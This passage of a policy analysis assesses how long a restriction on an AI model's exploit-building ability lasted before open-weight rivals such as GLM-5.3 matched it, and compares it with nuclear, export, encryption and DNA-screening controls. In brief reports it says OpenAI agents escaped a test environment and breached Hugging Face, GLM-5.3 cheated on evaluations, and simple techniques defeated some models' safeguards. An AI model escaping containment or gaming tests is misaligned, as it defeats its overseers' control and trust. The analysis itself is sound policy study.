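Anthropic was more specific about what it was restricting. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but that in internal tests the company was more worried by the model's ability to turn a flaw into the building blocks of an attack and combine them into a complete one. A rival that matches Mythos Preview only at finding flaws is therefore not an equivalent for this purpose.

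| Date in 2026 | Days since the restriction began | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Claude Mythos Preview | Vetted organisations |
| April | 23 at most | GPT-5.5 | Anyone, with refusals that vetted users could have relaxed |
| 9 June | 63 | Claude Fable 5 | Anyone, with a weaker model answering flagged requests |
| 16 June | 70 | GLM-5.2, open weights | Anyone |
| By 27 July | 111 | Kimi K3, open weights | Anyone |
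| 14 August | 129 | GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service | Subscribers, with filters |
| 28 August | 143 | GLM-5.3, open weights | Anyone |

GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's lead almost immediately, at least on some tests. In CAISI's comparison, it beat Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles, though not at building exploits. By late June, OpenAI had made the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and it outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But OpenAI vetted the model's users, so access to this level of capability remained restricted even with a second supplier.

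The general sale of Fable 5 put more strain on the regime. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with filters added. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview at hacking and far above Claude Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable's filters flag. If the filters work, Fable should therefore be no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8. Based on its own tests and those of outside testers, Anthropic described breaking the filters as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". If someone has secretly found a reliable way through them, the regime failed the first test in June without outsiders knowing.

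Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model of the period to cause alarm. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released it one day after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and CAISI (2026) dates the open weights to 16 June. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried advanced hacking skill was becoming much cheaper, since GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as the American models it rivalled at general agent work. At hacking, though, it only matched a Claude model from February, and it solved none of the long attack challenges that Irregular gave it.

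Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July and then published the weights, as TechInformed confirms. In a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a network. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models completed it in six and seven. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer could not have got the same results from those models.

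The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it access. But their test network didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route for the attack. Kimi K3 was unrestricted and clearly dangerous if misused, but it wasn't as capable as Mythos Preview, since it never took full control of a target on ExploitBench.

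GLM-5.3 is the disputed case. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it. Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai also acknowledged it would lose control over how people changed and used the model once the weights were public.

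The two weeks ended on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced the restriction. If Z.ai published late, it was less than three weeks late, because CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model on 17 September.

The delay applied only to the model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists ordinary subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Z.ai had added systems that screened requests and monitored the model's work. If those systems were easy to get around, an attacker with a subscription could have started misusing the model on 14 August, day 129. Z.ai could still close that attacker's account, but doing so became pointless once the weights were out.

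### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos

The next table uses the figures in Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and trigger known flaws. ExploitGym, like ExploitBench, tests whether a model can exploit them, but each of its 869 tasks is either solved or not.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
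| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved within six hours | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Mythos 5 column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes its CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is more likely, because if Fable 5 had been passing hacking requests to Opus 4.8, it should have scored about the same as Opus 4.8, which got 78.1% on CyberGym.

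The CyberGym result made the headlines, but it is weak evidence of whether the restriction had ended. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, including Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy. CyberGym also measures the ability to find flaws, which wasn't Anthropic's main reason for the restriction. GLM-5.3 scored 24 points below Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and solved about half as many tasks on ExploitGym.

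The first test should use Mythos Preview as its benchmark instead of Mythos 5, because the regime began with Mythos Preview. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, less than three points above Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3. The two models would be nearly equal if these scores were comparable, but they may not be. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview, which is hard to reconcile with scores of 78% and 57%. Z.ai's method, which pools whatever a model achieves across three revisions of each task, may therefore have produced higher scores than CAISI's. However, Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are almost identical to those in the British and American institutes' joint report. Settling whether Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 are equal would require testing both under the same conditions.

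Other evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance but disagree about how capable it was. Fasano and colleagues, who considered it comparable to Mythos Preview, cited CAISI's finding that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their tests, simple techniques usually defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments see the Chinese model's release as reckless. But it also conceded that its head start was over and acknowledged that defenders could use GLM-5.3 too.

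Japan's AI Safety Institute, which does not sell models, published its own tests on 30 October. It found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That supports Z.ai's claim about the size of the improvement, but not the claim that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

Irregular's results need more careful interpretation. The firm saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multistage attacks, but the model broke its instructions in separate evaluations, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cheating can make a model's test score overstate its hacking skill, but it may also make the model more useful to a criminal, who only needs the attack to succeed.

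The strongest evidence that GLM-5.3 did not equal Mythos Preview is the lag of six to seven months that Barry found on Epoch's cyber index. But the index averages many skills, and the regime restricted one in particular. In Epoch's own Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on a current browser. It therefore probably had the kind of ability that Anthropic restricted, at a somewhat lower level than Mythos Preview. An assessor who wants to keep complete attacks out of criminals' hands should count it as an equivalent, but one who wants to preserve a lead on the hardest targets might not.

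GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly a supplier can cross a threshold. Z.ai kept the base model behind GLM-5.2 and gave it more reinforcement learning on coding, finding flaws and other long tasks. The ExploitBench score rose from 24% for GLM-5.2 to 54% for GLM-5.3, released two months later. Z.ai had wanted a model that was better at finding flaws, but it wrote that cyber ability had developed faster than it expected, and the largest gains came in building exploits. Forecasts based on the general capability index had put Z.ai level with Mythos Preview at the very end of December. That date may still prove right for general ability, but defenders who relied on it for hacking would have expected about four months more than they had.

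### The dispute over harm

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states obtained it, "it would be an actual disaster". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected that in that case attackers would gain new exploits for nearly all software, and wrote that "it would be chaos". After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

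Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, disagreed a little over a month after the weights came out. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview itself in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden change. He wrote that people who predicted crippling harm from open weights had made a falsifiable claim and were about to be proved wrong.

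A wave of critical flaws in widely used software then emerged, including PHP2Shell and others in the code-hosting platform GitLab. Some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026) returned to the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He still largely stood by it but was nervous, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also noted that a working exploit is only one part of an attack. Someone using the Firefox exploit would still have to set up a website and get victims to visit it.

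Lambert's evidence from September can't show that an open release in April would have been harmless, because Glasswing's partners and other defenders had spent the months in between finding and fixing flaws. If the weeks after GLM-5.3's release were calm, the restriction may have worked, attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, or the danger may have been exaggerated from the start. A calm September would be consistent with all three explanations, but they would justify very different policies for the next model.

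The incidents of the summer and autumn provide less evidence about open weights than the public argument assumed.

| Incident | Known role of AI | Known role of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke in | None in the attack; Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate |
| Automated attack on Taiwan's government | Attackers used open-source AI agents | Possible, but open agent software can run on a closed model |
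| Critical flaws disclosed in October | AI has sharply increased the number of flaws that people find | Not established |
| Theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October | Thieves hijacked an AI tool | Not established |

The attack on Taiwan comes closest to the harm that people feared, but GLM-5.3's open release can't have caused it. Researchers at the security firm Dream reported the attack in the same week that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, before anyone could download the weights. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, The Record reported in November, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves hijacked Binance's own tool, and the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI.

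A disclosed flaw isn't an attack either. Many disclosures come from defenders, and Z.ai's own models had found over 2,400 flaws by mid-August, more than 1,000 of them rated high or critical. The French technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, while the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%. At a steady share, twice as many flaws means about twice as many exploited flaws. The figures don't show whether the attackers used AI models, or which ones.

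The missing evidence would be hard to collect. When somebody misuses a closed model, its developer has logs and can sometimes identify the account, but someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a rented machine leaves no record with Z.ai. Investigators may see that an attack was unusually fast or automated but be unable to identify the model. A lack of attributed attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a closed one, though it isn't evidence of hidden harm.

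Some benefits of open models are better documented. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 because guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests for help with its investigation. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects. These cases support Lambert's view that open models give defenders some balance, but a regime that approved access for attack victims more quickly could have met Hugging Face's need without giving everyone the same model.

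According to the record up to early December 2026, disclosures and security teams' workloads had risen sharply, and AI had contributed to some serious attacks, but nobody had publicly shown that the release of GLM-5.3's weights caused a major one. This is evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. It is much weaker evidence against Brockman's, since he and Lambert both expected roughly a faster version of the existing threat.

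### Which tests the Mythos regime failed

If GLM-5.3 counts as an equivalent, Z.ai caused the regime to fail the first test on 28 August 2026. By then, three or four suppliers were above the restricted level: Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and perhaps Google. Removing one of the American companies or adding another careful closed supplier wouldn't have changed the date. This is consistent with the earlier combined estimate, in which open-weight suppliers accounted for nearly all of the risk.

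The regime passed the second test among the American suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all still vetting users for their least restricted hacking models in December, more than three months after the open release. They could have argued that this restraint no longer protected anyone, so it is mildly encouraging that they kept it. Z.ai is harder to classify. For two weeks it behaved like a member of the regime, giving selected partners early access for testing and withholding the weights, and then it stopped. But it had announced the end date at the start, so it is more accurate to call it an outsider that released slightly late than a member that changed its mind.

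The third test depends on the window. The 143 days equal 4.7 months, which is between the planning lag of four months and the favourable figure of seven. The next table compares the 143 days with estimates of how long defenders needed.

| Required window | Would have ended | Time missing when GLM-5.3's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| 168 days, from Landolt and colleagues' model | 22 September 2026 | 25 days |
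| Six months, for a short list of critical software | 7 October 2026 | 40 days |
| Two years, for open-source software in general | 7 April 2028 | More than 19 months |

The regime narrowly failed for critical software. On the schedule behind the six-month estimate, developers would have shipped their patches by early August and users would have been partway through installing them. The 40-day shortfall would therefore have hurt mainly organisations that update slowly, including many hospitals and local governments. For open-source software, the regime fell far short, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched more than two months after the open release.

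If Epoch's lower rating of GLM-5.3 is correct, most of these verdicts change. GLM-5.3 was still the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October, so by that measure no unrestricted equivalent had appeared after about six months. The regime would then have lasted as long as the 168-day window and roughly as long as the six-month one, falling short only of the two-year window. The lag would also have been longer than usual, as expected from simple arithmetic after the leaders make a large jump.

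Anthropic forecast in June that rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months, but by its own later assessment, the first rival did so in less than three.

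## Testing the estimate on nuclear and other export controls

Outsiders ended the restrictions on DALL-E 2 and Mythos Preview after about four and a half months. Governments have kept some other dangerous technologies scarce for decades, although many more suppliers could have sold them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their rules on nuclear sales, dates from 1975 and had grown to 45 members by 2008. A regime with that many suppliers should have failed almost at once, according to the formulas used so far.

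### Buying the means to make a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants produce the uranium. Reactors create plutonium inside their fuel, and reprocessing plants separate it out. A country that has only reactors can't make a bomb, so exporters can sell reactors and refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants.

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) traces who supplied the world's 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. It counts each country as one supplier, however many companies it has, because a company needs its government's permission to export. The effective number of suppliers is based on the same reasoning. In the early 1950s, seven countries could build all three kinds of facility: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, France, Norway and Sweden.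 The two superpowers wanted to stop the technology from spreading, but the other five had few qualms about selling it.

Gheorghe argues that more suppliers make it easier for a buyer to get a bomb, because they compete on price, quality and how little scrutiny they apply. A supplier that insists on inspections may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Even a buyer that negotiates with a single supplier benefits, because both sides know that other suppliers are available.

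India used this competition to its advantage. It signed an agreement with France in 1951 and told other Western suppliers enough about the talks to worry them. In 1955 Britain provided a better reactor design on better terms. The same year, while American officials were arranging a reactor sale, the head of India's programme accepted an invitation to Moscow. Canada and the United States jointly supplied another reactor, and American companies helped India set up its first reprocessing plant. India refused international inspections of what it imported. It produced plutonium in 1964 and tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from the reactor that Canada and the United States had supplied.

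### When the great powers form a cartel

A cartel of suppliers can take away the buyer's advantage if all its members refuse the same sales and demand the same inspections. In Gheorghe's theory, only great powers can create such a cartel, because only they can put enough pressure on the other suppliers. A single great power does this best, and several great powers in intense rivalry do it worst. With two, the outcome depends on how hostile they are to each other.

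The next table shows her three periods. The last column gives each period's length divided by the number of countries that acquired the bomb.

| Period | Great powers | Control over sales | New nuclear-armed states | Years per new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, intense rivals | Weak | 7 | 4.3 |
| 1975–90 | Two, milder rivals | Strong | 2 | 8 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Very strong | 1, while South Africa gave up its weapons | 24 |

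By the mid-1970s China, Italy, Pakistan, South Africa and West Germany had also entered the nuclear market, bringing the number of suppliers to at least twelve. India's test persuaded the superpowers to act together. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada (Verdier 2008, *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*). France and West Germany joined only under pressure. In January 1976 the group agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and to require intrusive inspections if such a sale went ahead.

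South Korea was one of the first buyers this affected. It wanted heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France, and American analysts thought it could have a bomb within ten years. The United States got France to withdraw in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea cancelled the French deal, and the United States threatened to cut off funding and nuclear trade. South Korea began to back down in January 1976 and had given up the project by 1981.

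Romania had more success at first. It bargained with suppliers in at least seven countries, and the Canadian offer was so generous that the head of Canada's state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978 a French company sold Romania hot cells, shielded chambers for extracting plutonium from used fuel. The French offer was cheaper than an American competitor's and came with less intrusive inspections. Romania extracted plutonium in 1985, but only on a small scale. It couldn't get the additional foreign help it needed to expand the laboratory into an industrial plant.

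### Doubts about the nuclear record

Ten nuclear-armed states are a small sample from which to draw a pattern. If the early pace of seven in 30 years had continued, there would have been a 28% chance of two or fewer new ones in the second period and about a 2% chance of one or fewer in the third. The slowdown after the suppliers' group was created could therefore plausibly be luck, though the one after 1991 is hard to attribute to luck. Gheorghe's better evidence for the second period is that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply and several buyers failed to get what they had asked for.

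Factors other than the balance of power, such as stronger treaties and norms against nuclear weapons, could also explain the trend. The political scientist Bryan Early points out in *Article Review 136* (2020) that these grew steadily over the same years. Suppliers also learned from experience. The United States promoted nuclear exports in the 1950s without fully understanding the risk, but after India's test no exporter could be as unaware of it. On Early's view, suppliers may remain cautious even if the great powers fall out.

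Gheorghe expects the opposite. The publisher's description of her 2026 book, *Market of Doom*, warns that the conditions that once helped the bomb spread are returning as several great powers compete again. Saudi Arabia has already played suppliers off against one another, and China has sold nuclear technology to Pakistan despite the group's rules. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from January 2026, also says that great-power competition is eroding the system. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership*, says the United States is losing its dominance of nuclear exports and, with it, its ability to set the rules. Nobody can test Gheorghe's prediction yet, because her data end in 2014 and contain no period with several great powers.

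### Willing members and coerced ones

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain how the superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons when they could not police every country. In the model, most countries prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they willingly give up the bomb if they expect their neighbours to do the same. The superpowers coerce the few that want it regardless, which also keeps the rest willing. They have to do this together, because a country under pressure from only one could turn to the other for help.

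A made-up example shows why willing compliance matters so much. Suppose 100 countries could build a nuclear bomb, coercing each one costs 2 units a year, and the superpowers will spend at most 20 units a year, enough to coerce ten countries. The regime holds if the other 90 comply willingly, but if only 80 do, the superpowers can coerce just ten of the remaining 20, and the other ten are free to build a bomb.

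In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews by several scholars, the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputed Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why the superpowers began to collude. They attribute it to trouble with newly nuclear allies, such as France and China. Nuti thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike America and its fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany mattered more. He also argues that both superpowers tolerated proliferation when they had more urgent priorities, as when the Soviet Union didn't criticise India's nuclear test. Julia Macdonald asked who would pay for enforcement once only one superpower was left, and whether China would collude as the Soviet Union had.

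Verdier works out what it takes to win over a single country. Let z be what it would gain by having the bomb when its rival doesn't, and c the cost of building one. The superpowers offer a reward, a, for giving up the bomb and threaten a punishment, d, for refusing. The country accepts if

**a + d ≥ z − c.**

If z is 10 and c is 4, the reward and the threatened punishment must add up to at least 6. Offering every country the same reward is simple but wasteful, because the reward must satisfy the most reluctant country. If three countries need rewards of 1, 3 and 8, uniform rewards total 24, while separate deals total 12. Verdier therefore expects a mixture of uniform offers and separate deals. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was enough for countries such as Mexico. South Korea needed threats and a promise that American troops would stay. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty.

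The models of Verdier and of Coe and Vaynman concern countries that want nuclear weapons, but the same reasoning applies to suppliers, as France's compensation shows. A physical bottleneck also helps by raising the cost c, because the harder something is to make, the less the regime has to pay or threaten. But a supplier that has already trained an AI model can publish the weights at almost no cost.

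### Why some countries help anyway

Gheorghe assumes that suppliers mainly want market share. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, finds little sign that money explains the most dangerous transfers. What matters most in his data is the supplier's strategic position. A review of his later book in Strategic Studies Quarterly lists three conditions:

- Countries that can project military power over a buyer are less likely to help it, because a bomb would limit what they can do there.
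- Countries are more likely to help a buyer that shares an enemy with them.
- Countries that are vulnerable to pressure from a superpower are less likely to help anyone. The Cato Institute's review gives the example of a country that relies on a superpower to protect it and would risk that protection.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig studied help with weapon design, bomb material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. Only six suppliers gave such help, to twelve recipients. Gheorghe also includes ordinary reactors, where companies compete much as they do in other industries. Kroenig concedes that broad generalisations from so few cases are risky.

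His second condition doesn't apply to open-weight AI. A government that helps an ally build a bomb chooses the recipient and can expect the danger to fall mostly on a shared enemy, but a developer that publishes weights gives them to everyone, including criminals in its own country.

### Why one defection didn't end nuclear control

If twelve nuclear suppliers each defect at the assumed rate, λ, of 0.05 a year, the first defection should come after 20 months on average. France sold the hot cells to Romania about two years after the group had adopted its rules. The close match is luck, because λ was only an assumption, and the sale may not have broken the letter of the rules. But a supplier did offer a lenient deal about as early as the formula predicts. The formula is wrong about the period after the sale, when very little happened.

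Each nuclear sale serves one buyer and often leaves that buyer dependent on further help. Delivery takes years and involves large, visible equipment, so other governments have time to find out and intervene. Even a supplier that ignores the rules can equip only a few countries. After 1991, India, Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan could all have sold enrichment or reprocessing technology from outside the group, but few buyers dared to deal with them.

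The exceptions were serious, since Pakistani enrichment technology reached Iran and North Korea. Gheorghe credits it with making North Korea a nuclear power. This probably overstates its role, because North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium from its own reactor. The regime failed by the strict standard for AI models, under which one unrestricted supplier is enough to defeat the controls, but it kept most other buyers from getting the bomb.

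Enforcement explains much of the difference. Bell et al. (2023) put American military, economic and nuclear-industry power first among the reasons for the policy's success. The United States could offer a supplier compensation, threaten a buyer's electricity supply and withdraw troops. No AI developer has comparable leverage over a rival.

### CoCom and the foreign availability test

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted Western sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. The members had no treaty, but they agreed on lists of controlled goods. A company that wanted to sell a listed item usually needed permission from its own government and the consent of all the other members. But each country enforced the rules itself, so controlled goods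 could get out through the member with the most careless customs service.

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine described the equipment to Japanese officials as a simpler model that it was allowed to export. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, and the sale became public in 1987, about four years after the first machines arrived. The US Congress then barred the offending companies from the American market for three years.

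If a member can profit from cheating for four years before anyone responds, the formula for price cartels allows only two equal members at a yearly discount factor of 0.9, yet CoCom survived with 17. Its members feared the Soviet Union and relied on the United States for protection, so they had a high m, the value a supplier places on keeping the restriction for reasons other than profit.

CoCom did more to delay the Soviet Union's access to technology than to prevent it. Soviet-bloc engineers copied IBM's System/360 computers, for example, but they had to reproduce the components and the factories as well as the design. Their first machines entered production in the early 1970s, several years after IBM began delivering the originals, and by then IBM had moved on to its next generation. It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused, because Soviet industry had many problems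 of its own.

Neutral countries and Asian countries with growing electronics industries weren't members, so American exporters complained that the controls lost them sales without protecting anybody. Congress responded by introducing a foreign availability test in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The government had to consider lifting a control if the Soviet bloc could get items of comparable quality elsewhere, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The president could keep the control for national security reasons, but was then supposed to negotiate with the foreign source to end that supply. In 1989 the Commerce Department used the test to lift controls on a common class of personal computers, which manufacturers in many countries were by then producing.

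This is close to the first test of failure for AI models, which is whether an unrestricted equivalent exists. Officials had to estimate how many computers a Taiwanese factory could ship, whereas a published model is available in any quantity from the first day. People can then dispute only its quality, such as whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and generally allowed companies to export only versions with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using idle time on computers he had access to.

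The controls had already failed to stop determined users. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program with strong encryption. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters also published the program's source code as a printed book, which they could legally export. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the software.

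Foreign companies wrote their own products too, as three surveys found.

| Survey | Foreign encryption products | Countries of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, December 1997 | 656 | 29 |
| Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University, June 1999 | 805 | 35 |
| Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, February 2016 | 546 | 54 |

Hoffman's group found strong encryption in at least 167 of the 805 products. The 2016 survey used its own search, so its results shouldn't be read as showing a decline. There may be fewer suppliers than products, because one company may sell several, but any of these counts is far above what a controlled-access regime could tolerate.

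American officials knew about the foreign products. When President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, he stated in his order that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, and he exempted encryption from the foreign availability rules. The exemption kept the controls in force for another three years. In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption products of any strength after a technical review.

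The controls kept weak encryption common abroad through the 1990s, because most people use whatever comes with their software. This presumably helped American intelligence agencies. Some servers still supported the old export-strength encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using it. A restriction on AI hacking tools would benefit less from people accepting defaults, because skilled attackers look for the best tool.

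### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that build it letter by letter. Someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus, so many of these companies compare each order with a database of known threats and check the customer's identity. Companies rather than governments set up this screening. Five founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members, now several dozen, account for roughly 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity by the consortium's own estimate.

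Covering 80% of the market can provide less than 80% protection, because a customer whom one provider refuses can try another, and the remaining fifth includes companies that screen poorly or not at all. Screening takes staff time and delays orders, so a provider that skips it can be cheaper and faster.

The companies that do screen orders also make mistakes. In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with several dozen providers, and nearly all of them shipped the DNA. The pieces were harmless as sold, and turning them into a virus takes considerable skill. But the result suggests that persuading every provider to screen would not be enough unless the screening also improved.

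Nobody has publicly linked an attack to a DNA order that slipped through screening, but this is weak evidence that screening works, because so few people have both the skill and the wish to try. The regime has some of the advantages of nuclear control, since a provider has to manufacture and ship every order, can keep a record, and can be ordered by a government to stop. Benchtop machines that print DNA in the customer's laboratory weaken those advantages, unless their makers build in screening.

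### Which side AI models are on

| Regime | Capable suppliers | Outsider or defector | How long it held | What it achieved | What slowed copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | At least 12 countries in the mid-1970s | France's lenient sale to Romania; Pakistan | Since 1975, with leaks | Few new nuclear powers | Large plants, scarce materials, years of work |
| CoCom | 17 member countries, plus neutral and Asian producers | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg; Asian computer makers | 44 years, with leaks | Delayed Soviet technology | Factories, components and know-how |
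| US encryption controls | Makers of hundreds of foreign products | Pretty Good Privacy; foreign software companies | Failed against determined users from 1991; formally eased in 2000 | Slowed everyday use abroad | Almost nothing |
| DNA screening | Dozens of providers | Providers that don't screen | Since 2009, never complete | Unknown; stops some careless orders | Manufacture and delivery of each order |
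| Mythos Preview | Three or four developers | Z.ai, with GLM-5.3 | 143 days, if GLM-5.3 counts as an equivalent | A head start for defenders | Nothing once the weights were public |

The number of suppliers doesn't explain which restrictions lasted. CoCom lasted many years longer than the encryption controls, and nuclear control became stricter as more exporters joined it. The lasting regimes covered goods that someone had to build and deliver one at a time, and powerful governments enforced them. Price cartels tolerated outsiders for a similar reason.

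Published weights are like encryption software, since one release supplies everyone permanently. A closed model is more like a nuclear plant or a DNA order, since its developer has to serve each customer and can stop. If a closed supplier drops its vetting, a government or court could still make it restore the checks, so a regime made up only of closed suppliers might survive a defection.

Training a frontier model, like enriching uranium, depends on specialized equipment that only a few companies can make, in this case enormous numbers of advanced chips. Controls on chips can therefore limit how many suppliers emerge and how soon. They do much less once a model is public, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one, and attackers can rent what they need. Hardware would still limit someone who wanted to run thousands of attacks at once.

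In the estimate, a hardware bottleneck therefore mainly affects the lag and the number of developers that catch up within the window. It doesn't make a defection any less final. But as the combined calculation showed, a bottleneck that delays open-weight releases by only a couple of months can greatly improve the odds that a six-month restriction lasts.

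## Ways to make a regime survive more suppliers

In the combined calculation, a six-month restriction with three closed suppliers and two open-weight ones had a 46% chance of lasting. If the tolerated risk, R, is 20%, that chance must be at least 80%. The table shows how much each input would have to change, on its own, to raise the chance to 80%.

| Input | Value in the example | Value needed for an 80% chance |
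|---|---|---|
| Closed suppliers' defection rate, λ | 0.05 a year each | None is low enough; a rate of zero gives 49% |
| Separate open-weight decisions | Two, each with a 30% chance of release | One joint decision with a chance just under 15% |
| Each open-weight supplier's chance of release, q | 30% | Under 8% |
| Earliest open-weight release | 3 months | About 5¼ months |
| Required window, W | 6 months | About 3.9 months |

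Making all three closed suppliers perfectly reliable would hardly help, but lengthening the lag or shortening the window by a little over two months would be enough. Using the four-month planning figure for cyber restrictions gives much the same answer, since that lag is two months shorter than a six-month window.

### Rules that bind several suppliers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. Participating developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help the government choose those partners. The order explicitly does not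 authorise mandatory licensing for developing or publishing models.

It never mentions open weights. Officials showed companies the resulting framework in August, and it left out open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. But according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an exempt model might face review later if its capabilities jumped, and Axios thought the administration was considering ways to regulate open models.

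As reported, the framework covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not the Chinese developers or any American company that publishes its weights. The three closed suppliers it covers account for very little of the risk. Binding them together raised the example's odds only from 46% to 48%.

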